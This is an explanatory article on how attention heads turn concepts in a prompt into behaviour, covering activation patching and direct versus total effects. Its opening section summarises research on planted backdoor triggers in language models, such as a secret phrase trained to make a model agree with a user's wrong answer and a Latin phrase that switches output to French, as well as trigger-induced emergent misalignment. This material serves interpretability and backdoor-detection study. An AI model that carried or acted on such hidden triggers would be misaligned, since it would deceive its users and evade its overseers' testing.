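# How attention heads turn a concept in the prompt into behaviour, and how their direct and total effects are measured

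## Background on attention heads, concept triggers and interventions

A language model that answers "Lima" when a user asks for the capital of Peru will sometimes answer "Quito" if the user adds "I think the answer is Quito". The question and what the model has learned about Peru are the same in both cases. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) collects such reversals by running each question with and without a cue like this suggestion and keeping the cases where the answer changes. Because the cue and the answer are at different places in the text, researchers look for the connection in attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one place to another.

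A concept trigger is a concept that changes what the model does when it appears in the context, however it is worded. One example is a user's suggested answer. Another is a harmful purpose in a request, which makes most chat models refuse. A passage of French is a third, since it often leads the model to write more French. A string trigger is a fixed sequence of characters that has the same effect, usually because someone trained the model to respond to it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) uses the question about Peru to explain how this is done. Training teaches a small model to give the correct answer whatever the user suggests, but in a fraction of the examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question and the target answer agrees with the user. A working trigger of this sort produces agreement on nearly 100% of test prompts that contain the phrase,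 while accuracy without the phrase stays at about 88%. "Quartz ledger" has no connection in meaning to agreeing, and a tester could find the phrase only by guessing it.

Security researchers call a planted trigger a backdoor, and they distinguish several kinds. The survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) separates explicit triggers (characters or sentences) from implicit ones, such as a writing style or a sentence structure. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) puts triggers made of concepts in a separate class.

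Real triggers do not always fit neatly into the categories of string and concept. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers planted a three-word Latin phrase that turns English output into French. The phrase worked 98.9% of the time in its original order. Four of the five other word orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, a full reversal, worked 69.8% of the time. This string trigger therefore tolerates some reordering, though the model presumably does not respond to what the Latin means.

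### Telling a concept from a string

One control is to paraphrase the trigger, keeping the concept but changing the words, and check whether the behaviour persists. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned the open model Qwen 2.5 14B on harmful examples whose prompts all asked for a response beginning "it looks like a duck". The fine-tuned model then answered unrelated, open-ended questions, and GPT-4o scored the answers. With the instruction in the prompt, 17.5% of the answers were coherent but misaligned, compared with almost none without it. Other wordings worked about as well: 23.8% for "it quacks like a duck", 17.5% for "it walks like a duck" and 15.0% for "it's probably a duck".

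Every variant contains the word "duck", and a model that had learned to react to that single word would give much the same figures, so the data are not enough to support Saxena's conclusion that the model learned the concept and not the phrase. A companion experiment has the same problem. Its trigger was an instruction to answer inside a pair of formatting tags, and rewording it cut the rate from 21.8% to 11.2% and 10.0%, but both rewordings kept the tags. The results rule out a trigger that needs the whole sentence verbatim. Ruling out a short string inside the sentence would require a paraphrase that describes the bird without naming it.

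The opposite control keeps the wording and removes the concept. *XSTest* (2023), a test suite for models that refuse too readily, pairs "kill a Python process" (stop a running program) with "kill a person". It has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe counterparts, each a minimal edit of a safe one. *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (2026) applies the idea to single heads, using 30 pairs that share syntax and verb and differ only in the object noun. A head that responds equally to "kill" in both members of a pair is responding to the word. If it responds in only one, it may be responding to the harm or just to the wording of that particular noun. Agreement across many pairs with different nouns makes the concept the better explanation.

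The string trigger in Gaperon-8B needs a different control. Kulumba and colleagues scramble the nine word pieces of the Latin phrase, so the prompt still contains every piece but not the words they formed.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The model then keeps a running vector for each token position, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it, so the final vector at each position is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers added. Gaperon-8B, for example, has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, 1,024 in all, and its residual stream holds 4,096 numbers at each position.

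Two kinds of component do the writing. An attention head working at position $i$ looks at that position and all earlier ones, gives each a weight, and adds up what it takes from them. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of head $h$ in layer $l$ as

$$\text{head}^{l,h}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a^{l,h}_{i,j}\; x^{l-1}_j\, W^{l,h}_{OV}$$

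Here $x^{l-1}_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ just before the layer, $a_{i,j}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$ (the shares add up to one), and $W_{OV}$ is a learned matrix. The head's QK circuit sets the shares, and its OV circuit, $W_{OV}$, determines what the head copies.

The other kind of component is the MLP, a small feedforward network. It takes the vector at a single position, passes it through a nonlinear function and adds the result back at that position. The network's remaining operations, which rescale a vector or convert it to scores, also work on one position at a time, so only attention moves information between positions. If "I think the answer is Quito" affects the next token the model produces, one or more heads moved the suggestion to the position where the model predicts that token, possibly in several steps. An MLP may well then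 turn the suggestion into an answer. Because each position has access only to itself and earlier positions, the last position of the prompt is the only one with access to the whole text, as Kulumba and colleagues point out. The model also predicts the next token from this position, which is why so many of these experiments concentrate on it.

At the last position $n$ the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A further function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum and multiplication by a matrix is linear, the logits are a sum too:

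$$\text{logits} = \Big(x^0_n + \sum_{l,h}\text{head}^{l,h}_n + \sum_l \text{MLP}^l_n\Big)W_U$$

Every head therefore contributes a share of each logit by itself. The formula leaves out a step before the unembedding, in which the model divides the vector by a measure of the vector's spread or size. The split into shares is exact only if that divisor stays constant.

### Clean runs, corrupted runs and patching

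The standard experiment compares two runs of the same model. The clean run uses a prompt with the trigger, and the corrupted run uses a matched prompt without it. (Papers on backdoors often use "clean" for prompts without the trigger.) The usual measure of behaviour is the logit difference, which is the score of the triggered output minus the score of the default output, for example the logit of "Quito" minus the logit of "Lima". When the outputs are whole languages, Kulumba and colleagues use the average logit of a set of French tokens minus the average logit of a set of English ones.

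Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference for two reasons. If a component raises the logits of all city names equally, its effect cancels out. The logit difference is also close to linear in the residual stream, whereas adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Counting how often the final answer changes has a similar weakness, since a component can have a substantial effect without changing any answer.

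In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on one prompt and stores the activations. The experimenter then runs the model on the other prompt, replaces one component's activation with the stored value, and lets the model recompute everything after that point. To patch a single head, the experimenter replaces the head's output vector. Some studies replace it at every position and others only at the position where the answer appears.

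Patching can be done in two directions. Denoising puts a clean value into the corrupted run to test whether this restores the triggered behaviour, while noising puts a corrupted value into the clean run to test whether the behaviour breaks. The two often give different results, because a component can be necessary without being sufficient, or the reverse.

To compare results across prompts, experimenters rescale the logit difference $LD$:

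$$\text{recovery}\,(\%) = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}} \times 100$$

Suppose "Quito" leads "Lima" by 3 in the clean run and trails by 3 in the corrupted run. If copying one head's clean value into the corrupted run brings the difference to −1.5, that head has recovered 25% of the effect. For noising, Kulumba and colleagues report 100 minus this figure and call it mitigation. Either number can fall below 0% or exceed 100%. A mitigation above 100% means that the patch pushed French below its level without the trigger. *Many Biases, One Circuit* defines "recovery" differently, as the share of flipped answers that return to the original one when a head gets its value from the uncued run. A high figure there means that the trigger's effect has gone, whereas in the formula above it means that the effect has come back.

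An intermediate score can also be misleading. In the example, a patch that broke the model and made the logits for "Quito" and "Lima" equal would bring their difference to 0 and score 50%. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this kind of false positive and advise checking the two logits separately.

### What to put in place of the original

A patching result concerns only the difference between the two prompts. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that handle the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds those that handle the language, but may miss the components that recall where buildings are, since both runs use them. For a concept trigger, the corrupted prompt should remove the concept and change as little else as possible. It also helps if both prompts have the same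 number of tokens, because otherwise the same position can hold different parts of the sentence in the two runs.

Ablation removes a component's contribution and does not require a matched prompt. Zero ablation replaces the component's activation with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. Resample ablation uses the activation from a run on another prompt, which is the same as noising when that prompt is the corrupted one. Zero ablation is the crudest of the three. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for this kind of analysis, labels it out of distribution by construction, because later layers receive an input unlike any in training, which alone may change the output.

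Random noise raises the same worry. Instead of writing a corrupted prompt, an experimenter can add noise to the vectors of the key tokens. Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared the two methods in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise gave peak effects two to five times as high as swapping in a similar word did. In the smaller GPT-2, it made a head that earlier work had found helpful look harmful. They recommend swapping words. Kulumba and colleagues still used noise on the trigger tokens, averaging over five random draws for each of 100 prompts. Averaging makes the baseline more stable, but it does not make the noisy vectors more like real text, so the exact percentages from that study should be read with some caution.

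Controls on the patch itself also help. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) repeats each patch with an equal number of randomly chosen heads from outside the suspected circuit, and again with values from a prompt that follows the same rule but uses unrelated tokens. The study treats the unrelated tokens as a negative control, so the real patch must have a larger effect. For a concept trigger, the same test could instead provide evidence for a head's role. If the head's value from a prompt that expresses the concept in entirely different words still produces the triggered output, the head is carrying something more general than the words.

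Recovery doesn't show how a head produces its effect, because the patched value passes through every later layer. It measures the head's total effect, which combines what the head itself adds to the logits (its direct effect) with whatever later heads and MLPs do in response. Some papers use these terms loosely. *HydraHead* (2026), for example, describes plain activation patching as a measure of direct effect. *Many Biases, One Circuit* sorts its heads into "readers", which attend mostly to the answer that the cue points at, and "writers", which have high recovery but attend mostly elsewhere. Patching three early readers together reversed only 17 of 76 flips caused by a suggested answer. But high recovery alone doesn't show that a writer's own output raises the wrong answer's score, since the writer might also be passing a signal to later components. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) draws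 a similar distinction for harmful requests, and measures separately whether a component's output contains information about harm and whether it pushes the model towards refusing.

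## How a head detects a concept and what it writes

A head's QK and OV circuits use separate weights, so researchers can study which concept the head responds to independently of how it changes the output.

### From query to output

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the account of a head that later circuit studies build on. They write vectors as columns with matrices on the left, whereas Ferrando and colleagues write rows with matrices on the right. For a head at position $i$, often the last position of the prompt, the steps are:

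1. The head multiplies the residual stream vector $x_i$ by a matrix $W_Q$. The result is the query, a short vector of perhaps 64 or 128 numbers.
2. For position $i$ and each earlier position $j$, it multiplies $x_j$ by a second matrix, $W_K$, to get a key of the same length.
3. The dot product of the query with each key gives an attention score. The score is high when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions.
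4. The softmax turns the scores into shares of attention.
5. A third matrix, $W_V$, turns each $x_j$ into a value vector.
6. The head adds up the values in proportion to the shares, and a fourth matrix, $W_O$, expands the sum to the size of the residual stream.

As formulas, with the scaling by head size $d$ that Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) include in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, this is

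$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Because of the softmax, the attention a position gets depends on the other positions' scores as well as its own. Suppose the last position of the Peru prompt could attend to only three tokens, with a score of 4 for "Quito" and 1 for each of the others. "Quito" would get 91% of the attention. If one of the other scores also rose to 4, the share for "Quito" would fall to 49%, although its own score had not changed.

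$W_Q$ and $W_K$ enter the formulas only as the product $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, which belongs to the QK circuit, and $W_O$ and $W_V$ only as $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, which belongs to the OV circuit. $W_{QK}$ affects only where the head attends, and $W_{OV}$ affects only what it copies from those positions. For a concept trigger, the QK circuit detects the concept and the OV circuit produces the response. Some experiments use this separation to change what the heads copy while holding the attention shares fixed.

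The separation also limits what one head can do, as Elhage and colleagues found in small models with a single layer of attention and no MLPs. One head might raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". It does both by attending to "keep" and copying the same vector from it, so it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The destination token can only scale what the head copies from a given source. A single head therefore can't produce different responses to the same vector at a trigger token in different contexts. That takes other components, such as a second head or a later MLP.

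### Splitting scores and outputs into features

An attention score is a single number, which doesn't reveal what about the two tokens produced it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split the score up with sparse autoencoders. These are networks that researchers train to rewrite a residual stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and ideally it stands for one recognisable property, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". Let $f_m(x)$ be the strength of feature $m$ in the vector $x$, and $d_m$ its direction. Replacing both vectors in the score by their features gives, before scaling,

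$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j \approx \sum_{m,n} f_m(x_i)\, f_n(x_j)\; d_m^\top W_{QK}\, d_n$$

Each term pairs a feature on the query side with a feature on the key side. It is large only if both features are active and the head's weights link them. Kamath and colleagues call this list of terms a QK attribution. The terms add up exactly to the attention score when the list also includes a constant bias and the part of each vector that the dictionary does not capture.

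The output is simpler to split, because it is linear once the attention shares are known. Feature $n$ at position $j$ contributes

$$a_{ij}\, f_n(x_j)\; u^\top W_{OV}\, d_n$$

along a direction $u$, which may be that of a later feature or of an output token. This is the OV attribution.

Kamath and colleagues used both halves to find out how Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 answers "Yes" when the prompt states that bananas are yellow and "No" when it states that they are red. They found two sets of heads that attend from the colour word back to "banana". In the "concordance heads", yellow and banana features together raise the attention score, and red and banana features lower it. In the "discordance heads", these effects are reversed. The concordance heads write a feature for plausible properties of things, and the discordance heads write one for discordant statements. The two answers differed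 because different heads carried the features on "banana" forward. Those features also varied somewhat between the two prompts, but not in a way that explained the answers. The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of that.

Kamath and colleagues then tested this explanation by weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one, only in the query-side input to these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer flipped from "Yes" to "No". The same heads behaved as expected on "18+5=23?" and on the false version with a 6, so they aren't specific to colours. Flipping the answer from "No" to "Yes" took stronger steering. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may check different aspects of a statement,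 while a single discordance head could be enough to reject it.

A score can also depend mainly on the key. In multiple-choice questions, Kamath and colleagues found heads that attend to a "correct answer" feature. Part of the score came from that feature combined with the constant bias on the query side. These heads tend to attend to correct answers anywhere in the text, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. A concept trigger could work the same way, with a feature at the trigger that draws attention from almost any later position.

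Lee and colleagues described heads in similar detail without a dictionary of features. In Meta's open model Llama 3.1-8B, they studied heads that attend to list items belonging to a category named at the end of the prompt. For each category, they multiplied every entry of the final query by every entry of a matching item's key, and averaged the resulting tables across matching items. They subtracted the same average for items outside the category. For each of five categories, including fruits and animals, one query direction and one key direction accounted for nearly all of the difference. Swapping the parts of two items' keys that lay in the space of the five key directions moved attention from one category to another, much more than the same swap in a random space of equal size. Some attention did not move, so the heads must also use something outside these five directions.

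In both of these studies the head matches a concept and may write something else. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, analyse the special case where the two coincide. Their idealised head has one concept direction $v$ in both circuits:

$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{d}}W_{QK} = \gamma\, v v^\top, \qquad W_{OV} = \lambda\, v v^\top$$

with $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ positive. If $c_i$ is the strength of the concept at position $i$, the score becomes $\gamma\, c_i c_j$, and the head adds more of the concept wherever it finds some already. Goldberg and colleagues report heads with positive alignment in both circuits for every concept and model they studied. Removing these heads narrowed the gap between the tokens with the strongest concept signal and the rest by more than removing random heads did. But in this idealised form a position with no trace of the concept ($c_i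 = 0$) spreads its attention evenly. Such a head could strengthen a concept inside the passage that expresses it, yet it couldn't pick the trigger out from a final position that the concept has not reached.

These methods all explain attention scores, but the share of attention a position gets also depends on the scores at every other position. Kamath and colleagues can list the negative terms but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. This is a particular problem for triggers, because a head could attend to A when A is present and to B otherwise, simply because A's keys score higher. Adding A to the prompt would then change the output both through what the head copies from A and through what it no longer copies from B. Another complication is that many models encode position by rotating queries and keys, which affects the score without appearing in the residual stream.

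### A head that matches rhymes

In most of these examples the researchers began with a prompt and looked for the heads that mattered. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, began with individual heads instead. HeadVis is a viewer, built at Anthropic, that displays one head's attention across many ordinary texts. It can also compute QK and OV attributions for any pair of tokens, here using a dictionary of 10 million features. Luger and colleagues applied it to several heads in Claude Haiku 3.5.

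The simplest case is an induction head, which continues a repeated sequence. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" has just appeared again, the head attends to the earlier "B" and raises the score of "B" as the next token. A standard measure of induction tests for exact repeats, and induction heads in the early layers of Claude Haiku 3.5 often respond to these. Heads in the middle layers match more loosely. Some match words across languages, some match opposites, and one matches "aunt" with "uncle".

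Luger and colleagues analyze a head that matches rhymes. In one poem, a line ends in "dream" and a later line ends in "gleam", a word that had not appeared before. The head attends from the last token of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The largest term in the QK attribution pairs an "-ea sound at line end" feature on the query side with a "newline after an 'ee' sound" feature on the key side. The largest term in the OV attribution links a feature for a line break at the attended position to a feature that makes the model produce a line break. The OV side looks the same in an induction head that copies exact repeats.

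The head detects a rhyme but writes nothing about rhyme. From its output alone, it would look like a head that copies line breaks, and patching its output vector from one run into the other would carry over a line break. The concept affects only where the head attends, so a study of concept triggers needs to examine the QK side of a head as well as its effect on the logits.

### A head that attends to the odd one out

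A second head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attends mostly between places, people and teams, but Luger and colleagues could not work out its rule from ordinary text. In one passage it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although Jason Kidd is best known as a Nets player. So they wrote test sentences with one item that didn't belong. The head attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, and not to Modrić, who did.

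Luger and colleagues then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities and claimed that all five were in one country, when only four were. In 98% of the sentences, attention from the country to the foreign city was higher than to any of the other four. They call this same-set suppression.

The foreign city gets the most attention because the head lowers the scores of the other four. Luger and colleagues computed the head's query for each country and its key for each city, and subtracted the average query and the average key. They then compared queries with keys by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. A country's query had a mean similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, before the head's weights act, a country and its own cities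 have a similarity of +0.17, so $W_Q$ and $W_K$ make a positive similarity negative.

The pattern is much less tidy on real text. Some of the passages that activate the head have nothing to do with places, and in others it attends between places in the same region. Luger and colleagues conclude that they have isolated only part of what the head does.

### How one head feeds another

In one puzzling example, from an account of a trip to Zambia, the head put 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" on the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An article has no obvious connection with a country, but the QK attribution paired an Ivory Coast feature on the query side with a Zambian feature on the key side, so the position of "a" held information about Zambia. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell to 0.08. When they used Lusaka, the Zambian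 capital, it was 0.10.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the effect. With the other 51 African countries in place of "Ivory Coast", the median attention was 0.27, so most of the fall from 0.87 happens with a typical replacement, whether or not it matches the topic of the passage. Comparing 0.27 with 0.08 is a fairer measure of same-set suppression, and it shows an effect in the same direction.

An earlier head must have brought the information about Zambia to the position of "a". The one earlier word connected with Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. Luger and colleagues searched for heads that attend from "a" to that word and found one in an earlier layer, whose OV circuit writes the same Zambian features that the later head's key picks up. The use of one head's output as another head's input is called composition, and Elhage and colleagues divide it into three types:

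- In Q-composition, the earlier head writes to the position that the later head attends from. This alters the later head's query, and with it where that head attends.
- In K-composition, the earlier head writes to a position that the later head may attend to. This alters the key there and makes the position more or less attractive. The Zambia case is of this type.
- In V-composition, the earlier head also writes to the attended position, but the change reaches the value. The later head attends as before and carries different information away.

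The algebra follows from the formulas for a single head. Call the earlier head 1 and the later head 2, and let $i$ be "Ivory", $j$ be "a" and $m$ be "chikumbuso". Head 1 adds $a^{(1)}_{jm} W^{(1)}_{OV} x_m$ to the residual stream at $j$. Leaving aside scaling and anything that other layers do in between, the score of head 2 gains the term

$$a^{(1)}_{jm}\; x_i^\top\, W^{(2)}_{QK}\, W^{(1)}_{OV}\, x_m$$

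This term compares "Ivory" with "chikumbuso", although head 2 attends to "a". For V-composition, the corresponding product is $W^{(2)}_{OV} W^{(1)}_{OV}$. The two heads then act like a single "virtual" head that moves information from $m$ through $j$ to $i$.

Elhage and colleagues also use the size of these products to estimate how strongly two heads can interact. For K-composition, they divide the Frobenius norm (overall size) of $W^{(2)}_{QK} W^{(1)}_{OV}$ by the norm of each of the two matrices. In an attention-only model with two layers, high scores linked a first-layer head that attends to the previous token with the second-layer induction heads that depend on it. The first head labels each token with the one before it, so the later heads can find "the token after A". The researchers later found a bug in the code behind their chart of these scores. The corrected chart kept this link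 but showed more composition than they had reported, including a second first-layer head that two of the induction heads rely on. The score depends only on the weights, so two heads with a high score may not interact on a particular prompt.

The Zambia trace combines attention, features and weights from an actual passage. A stronger test would remove what the earlier head wrote and check whether attention to "a" falls. Kamath and colleagues ran an experiment closer to this on the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude Haiku 3.5 continues with "Sally". Earlier heads copy information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", where it becomes a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle, and later heads match on that feature. Kamath and colleagues removed the feature from the important heads' keys and left their values unchanged. The model stopped repeating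 "Sally" and offered generic names for aunts. They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads to get this result, so no single head was responsible.

### Several jobs in one head

Many attention heads have more than one job, although names like "the rhyme head" suggest only one. Earlier work identified an early-layer head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. HeadVis found two more behaviours of this head in ordinary text. The head attends between the parts of a long word that the tokenizer has split, as from "ability" to "interpret", and between the two parts of a split year, such as "1" and "776" in 1776. Its queries, keys and outputs fall into separate clusters for the three behaviours, so the behaviours are probably distinct.

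When Luger and colleagues tried the years in turn in a fixed prompt, the head's strong attention stopped after 1986, although attention patterns and attributions had both suggested that the head covers the years 1000 to 1999.

Most heads seem to have several functions, at least in small models. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) examined every head in GPT-2 Small and estimated that at least 90% of them have several unrelated roles. An experimenter who removes such a head to study a trigger also removes its other functions, and losing those may cause some of the change in output.

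A narrow set of prompts can also make a head with a general function look specialised. In Kamath and colleagues' multiple-choice examples, one head appeared to select the right answer. Luger and colleagues found no multiple-choice questions among the ordinary texts that activate this head most. The head was also active in sentiment classification and in dialogue between two speakers. In each case, its QK circuit matched content that the model had marked as relevant with a position about to produce such content, and its OV circuit copied that content. Their best guess is that this is one broad function, though they examined only a handful of examples and say they aren't fully convinced. The matched pairs in studies of concept triggers are similarly narrow. They can show that a head responds to a harmful request, for instance, but not that harm is what it generally responds to. Testing a head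 on unrelated text has become easier since June 2026, when the website Neuronpedia added HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*).

### Attention without effect

High attention to a trigger token is weak evidence that the token changes the output. Position $j$ contributes $a_{ij} W_{OV} x_j$ to the head's output, so even a 90% share of attention adds very little if $W_{OV} x_j$ is small. Elhage and colleagues observed that induction heads attend to the first token of a text when they find nothing to repeat. Because the value vectors at such positions are small, Elhage and colleagues recommend multiplying each attention share by the length of the value vector before interpreting a pattern. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats attention maps as correlations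 that can suggest a hypothesis, which researchers then have to test by ablation or a similar method.

A head can also make the expected output less likely by attending strongly to a token. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in GPT-2 Small in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. Their example is a head that makes "English" more likely when a Canadian city comes before "speaks". Montreal would need to be an exception, because most people there speak French. The head can make this exception by attending to "Montreal" at least as strongly as to other Canadian cities and copying a value from it that makes "English" less likely. The attention weights alone would not show that Montreal is an exception.

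## Direct, indirect and total effects of a head

A head that copies "Quito" to the last position of the Peru prompt may raise the score of "Quito" by itself, which is its direct effect. Later heads and MLPs may also use the head's output and then raise the score much further or lower it again. The head's total effect includes both its direct effect and these later changes.

### Definitions

Let $Y(t, o)$ be the logit difference when the model runs on prompt $t$ with the head's output set to $o$. Prompt 1 contains the trigger, and prompt 0 is the matched prompt without it. Without intervention, the head outputs $o_1$ on prompt 1 and $o_0$ on prompt 0, so $Y(1, o_1)$ is the logit difference of the clean run and $Y(0, o_0)$ is that of the corrupted run.

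The total effect is the drop in score when the experimenter patches the head's corrupted value into the clean run and lets all later components respond:

$$TE = Y(1, o_1) - Y(1, o_0)$$

For the direct effect, the experimenter makes the same replacement but holds every later component at its value from the clean run. With $\bar{Y}$ for the score under this restriction,

$$DE = Y(1, o_1) - \bar{Y}(1, o_0)$$

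The indirect effect is the total effect minus the direct effect, $IE = TE - DE$. It is the part of the head's effect that passes through later heads and MLPs, and it is negative when they counteract the head's direct effect.

The trigger can also influence the output without passing through the head. The bypass effect is the influence that remains when the head behaves as if the trigger were absent:

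$$BE = Y(1, o_0) - Y(0, o_0)$$

The head's total effect and the bypass effect add up to the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, because $Y(1, o_0)$ cancels when they are added. In the Peru example, this gap is 6. If noising one head cuts the lead of "Quito" from 3 to 1.5, the head's total effect is 1.5 and the bypass effect is 4.5.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave similar definitions for whole attention layers, which they studied in a 7-billion-parameter language model at Google DeepMind. However, they subtract the clean score from the patched one, so a layer that helps has a negative effect. They also define the indirect effect by a separate intervention, in which the layer keeps its normal value and the later components take their values from the run on the other prompt. Those values reflect every difference between the prompts, including differences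 that reached the later components without passing through the layer, so the indirect effect need not equal the total effect minus the direct effect.

### Deriving the direct effect

Holding all the later components fixed sounds like a laborious experiment, but it reduces to a dot product, because the logits are a sum with one term for each component. In most recent models, the division before the unembedding is part of a step called RMSNorm, which divides the final vector by its root mean square $\sigma$ and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. Take the column of the unembedding matrix for the triggered token, subtract the column for the default token, and multiply each entry by the matching constant. Call the result $w$. With $x^0$ for the token's original vector and $m$ for the output of an MLP, the logit difference is

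$$LD = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(x^0 + \sum_{\text{heads}} o + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} m\Big)\cdot w$$

A single head contributes $o \cdot w / \sigma$ to this sum. Researchers call this number the head's direct logit attribution. To get the direct effect, replace $o_1$ by $o_0$ for one head, and leave the other terms and $\sigma$ at their clean values. Every other term cancels in the subtraction:

$$DE = \frac{(o_1 - o_0)\cdot w}{\sigma}$$

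McGrath and colleagues derive the same expression for the logit of a single token. They first subtract the average logit over the whole vocabulary. Like taking a logit difference, this removes any change that affects all tokens equally.

A note by Wendler (2024), *Direct logit attribution*, splits the logits in a similar way. The logits contain one term for $o$ and another for $R(o)$, which is everything the later layers compute. Wendler calls these terms the direct and indirect effects. But $R(o)$ includes what the later layers would have written regardless of the head's output. Only the change from $R(o_0)$ to $R(o_1)$ is due to the head, and with $\sigma$ fixed this change gives exactly the indirect effect defined above.

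Freezing $\sigma$ is a simplification, because a head that writes a long vector can increase $\sigma$ and so shrink the contribution of every component. The direct effect leaves out this change of scale, but activation patching includes it because the model recomputes $\sigma$. Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect therefore puts the change of scale in the indirect effect. GPT-2 and other older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the vector's entries from each entry. This step is linear, so the sum still splits into one term per component.

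Several useful facts follow from the formula. The direct effect is cheap to compute: one clean and one corrupted run are enough for all the heads in a model. Activation patching needs another run for each head, which means 1,024 runs per prompt pair for a model the size of Gaperon-8B. A head's contribution also splits by source position, with position $j$ accounting for

$$\frac{a_{ij}\,(W_{OV}\, x_j)\cdot w}{\sigma}$$

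An experimenter can therefore check whether the contribution comes from the trigger's own tokens or from somewhere else in the prompt.

As McGrath and colleagues point out, a head has a direct effect only through what it writes at the last position, because only attention moves information between positions. A head that detects a trigger and marks it on the trigger's own tokens has a direct effect of exactly zero, even if the behaviour depends on it completely. The earlier head in the Zambia example, which wrote Zambian features at the position of "a", is one such head.

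### Why the attribution needs a baseline

Direct logit attribution requires only one run, with no corrupted run for comparison. It measures each head's contribution to the final score, $o_1 \cdot w / \sigma$, while the direct effect measures how much the trigger changes that contribution, so the two can rank heads differently. Some heads favour French tokens on almost any prompt. If one of them contributes 3.0 to the score for French with the trigger and 2.8 without it, its attribution is 3.0 but its direct effect is 0.2. Another head might contribute 0.4 with the trigger and −0.6 without it, which gives it an attribution of 0.4 and a direct effect of 1.0.

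The baseline matters less in the setting McGrath and colleagues studied. They measured how much each layer contributed to the model's most likely next word on factual prompts, and took the replacement values from prompts about other facts. Those values rarely promote the same word, so the baseline term is usually negligible. With zero ablation the term disappears, since a vector of zeros contributes nothing. Neither reason applies when the replacement values come from matched prompts for a concept trigger, because these prompts share most of their text and a head may write nearly the same vector in both runs.

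The subtraction should also use the same $\sigma$ for both runs. Suppose a head writes the same vector in both runs, with $o \cdot w = 30$, and $\sigma$ is 10 in the clean run and 12 in the corrupted run. Dividing by each run's own $\sigma$ gives 3.0 and 2.5, so the head would appear to have a direct effect of 0.5 even though its output didn't change.

### Measuring a head against an internal direction

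Nothing in the derivation requires the final layer or the unembedding. The residual stream is a sum at every depth, so an experimenter can replace $w$ with any direction $v$ and measure how much each earlier component contributed along it:

$$DE_v = \frac{(o_1 - o_0)\cdot v}{\sigma_l}$$

Here $\sigma_l$ is the scale of the normalisation step at the layer that reads the vector, again frozen at its clean value. The direction might be one that separates harmful from harmless requests in the middle of the model, or it might come from a later head. With the query side fixed, a head's attention score from position $i$ to position $j$, before scaling, is the dot product of $x_j$ with the direction $W_{QK}^\top x_i$. Projecting an earlier head's output at $j$ onto this direction gives the amount it added to the later head's score, ignoring any rotation that encodes position. Kamath and colleagues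 used the same kind of projection to compute OV attributions for later features.

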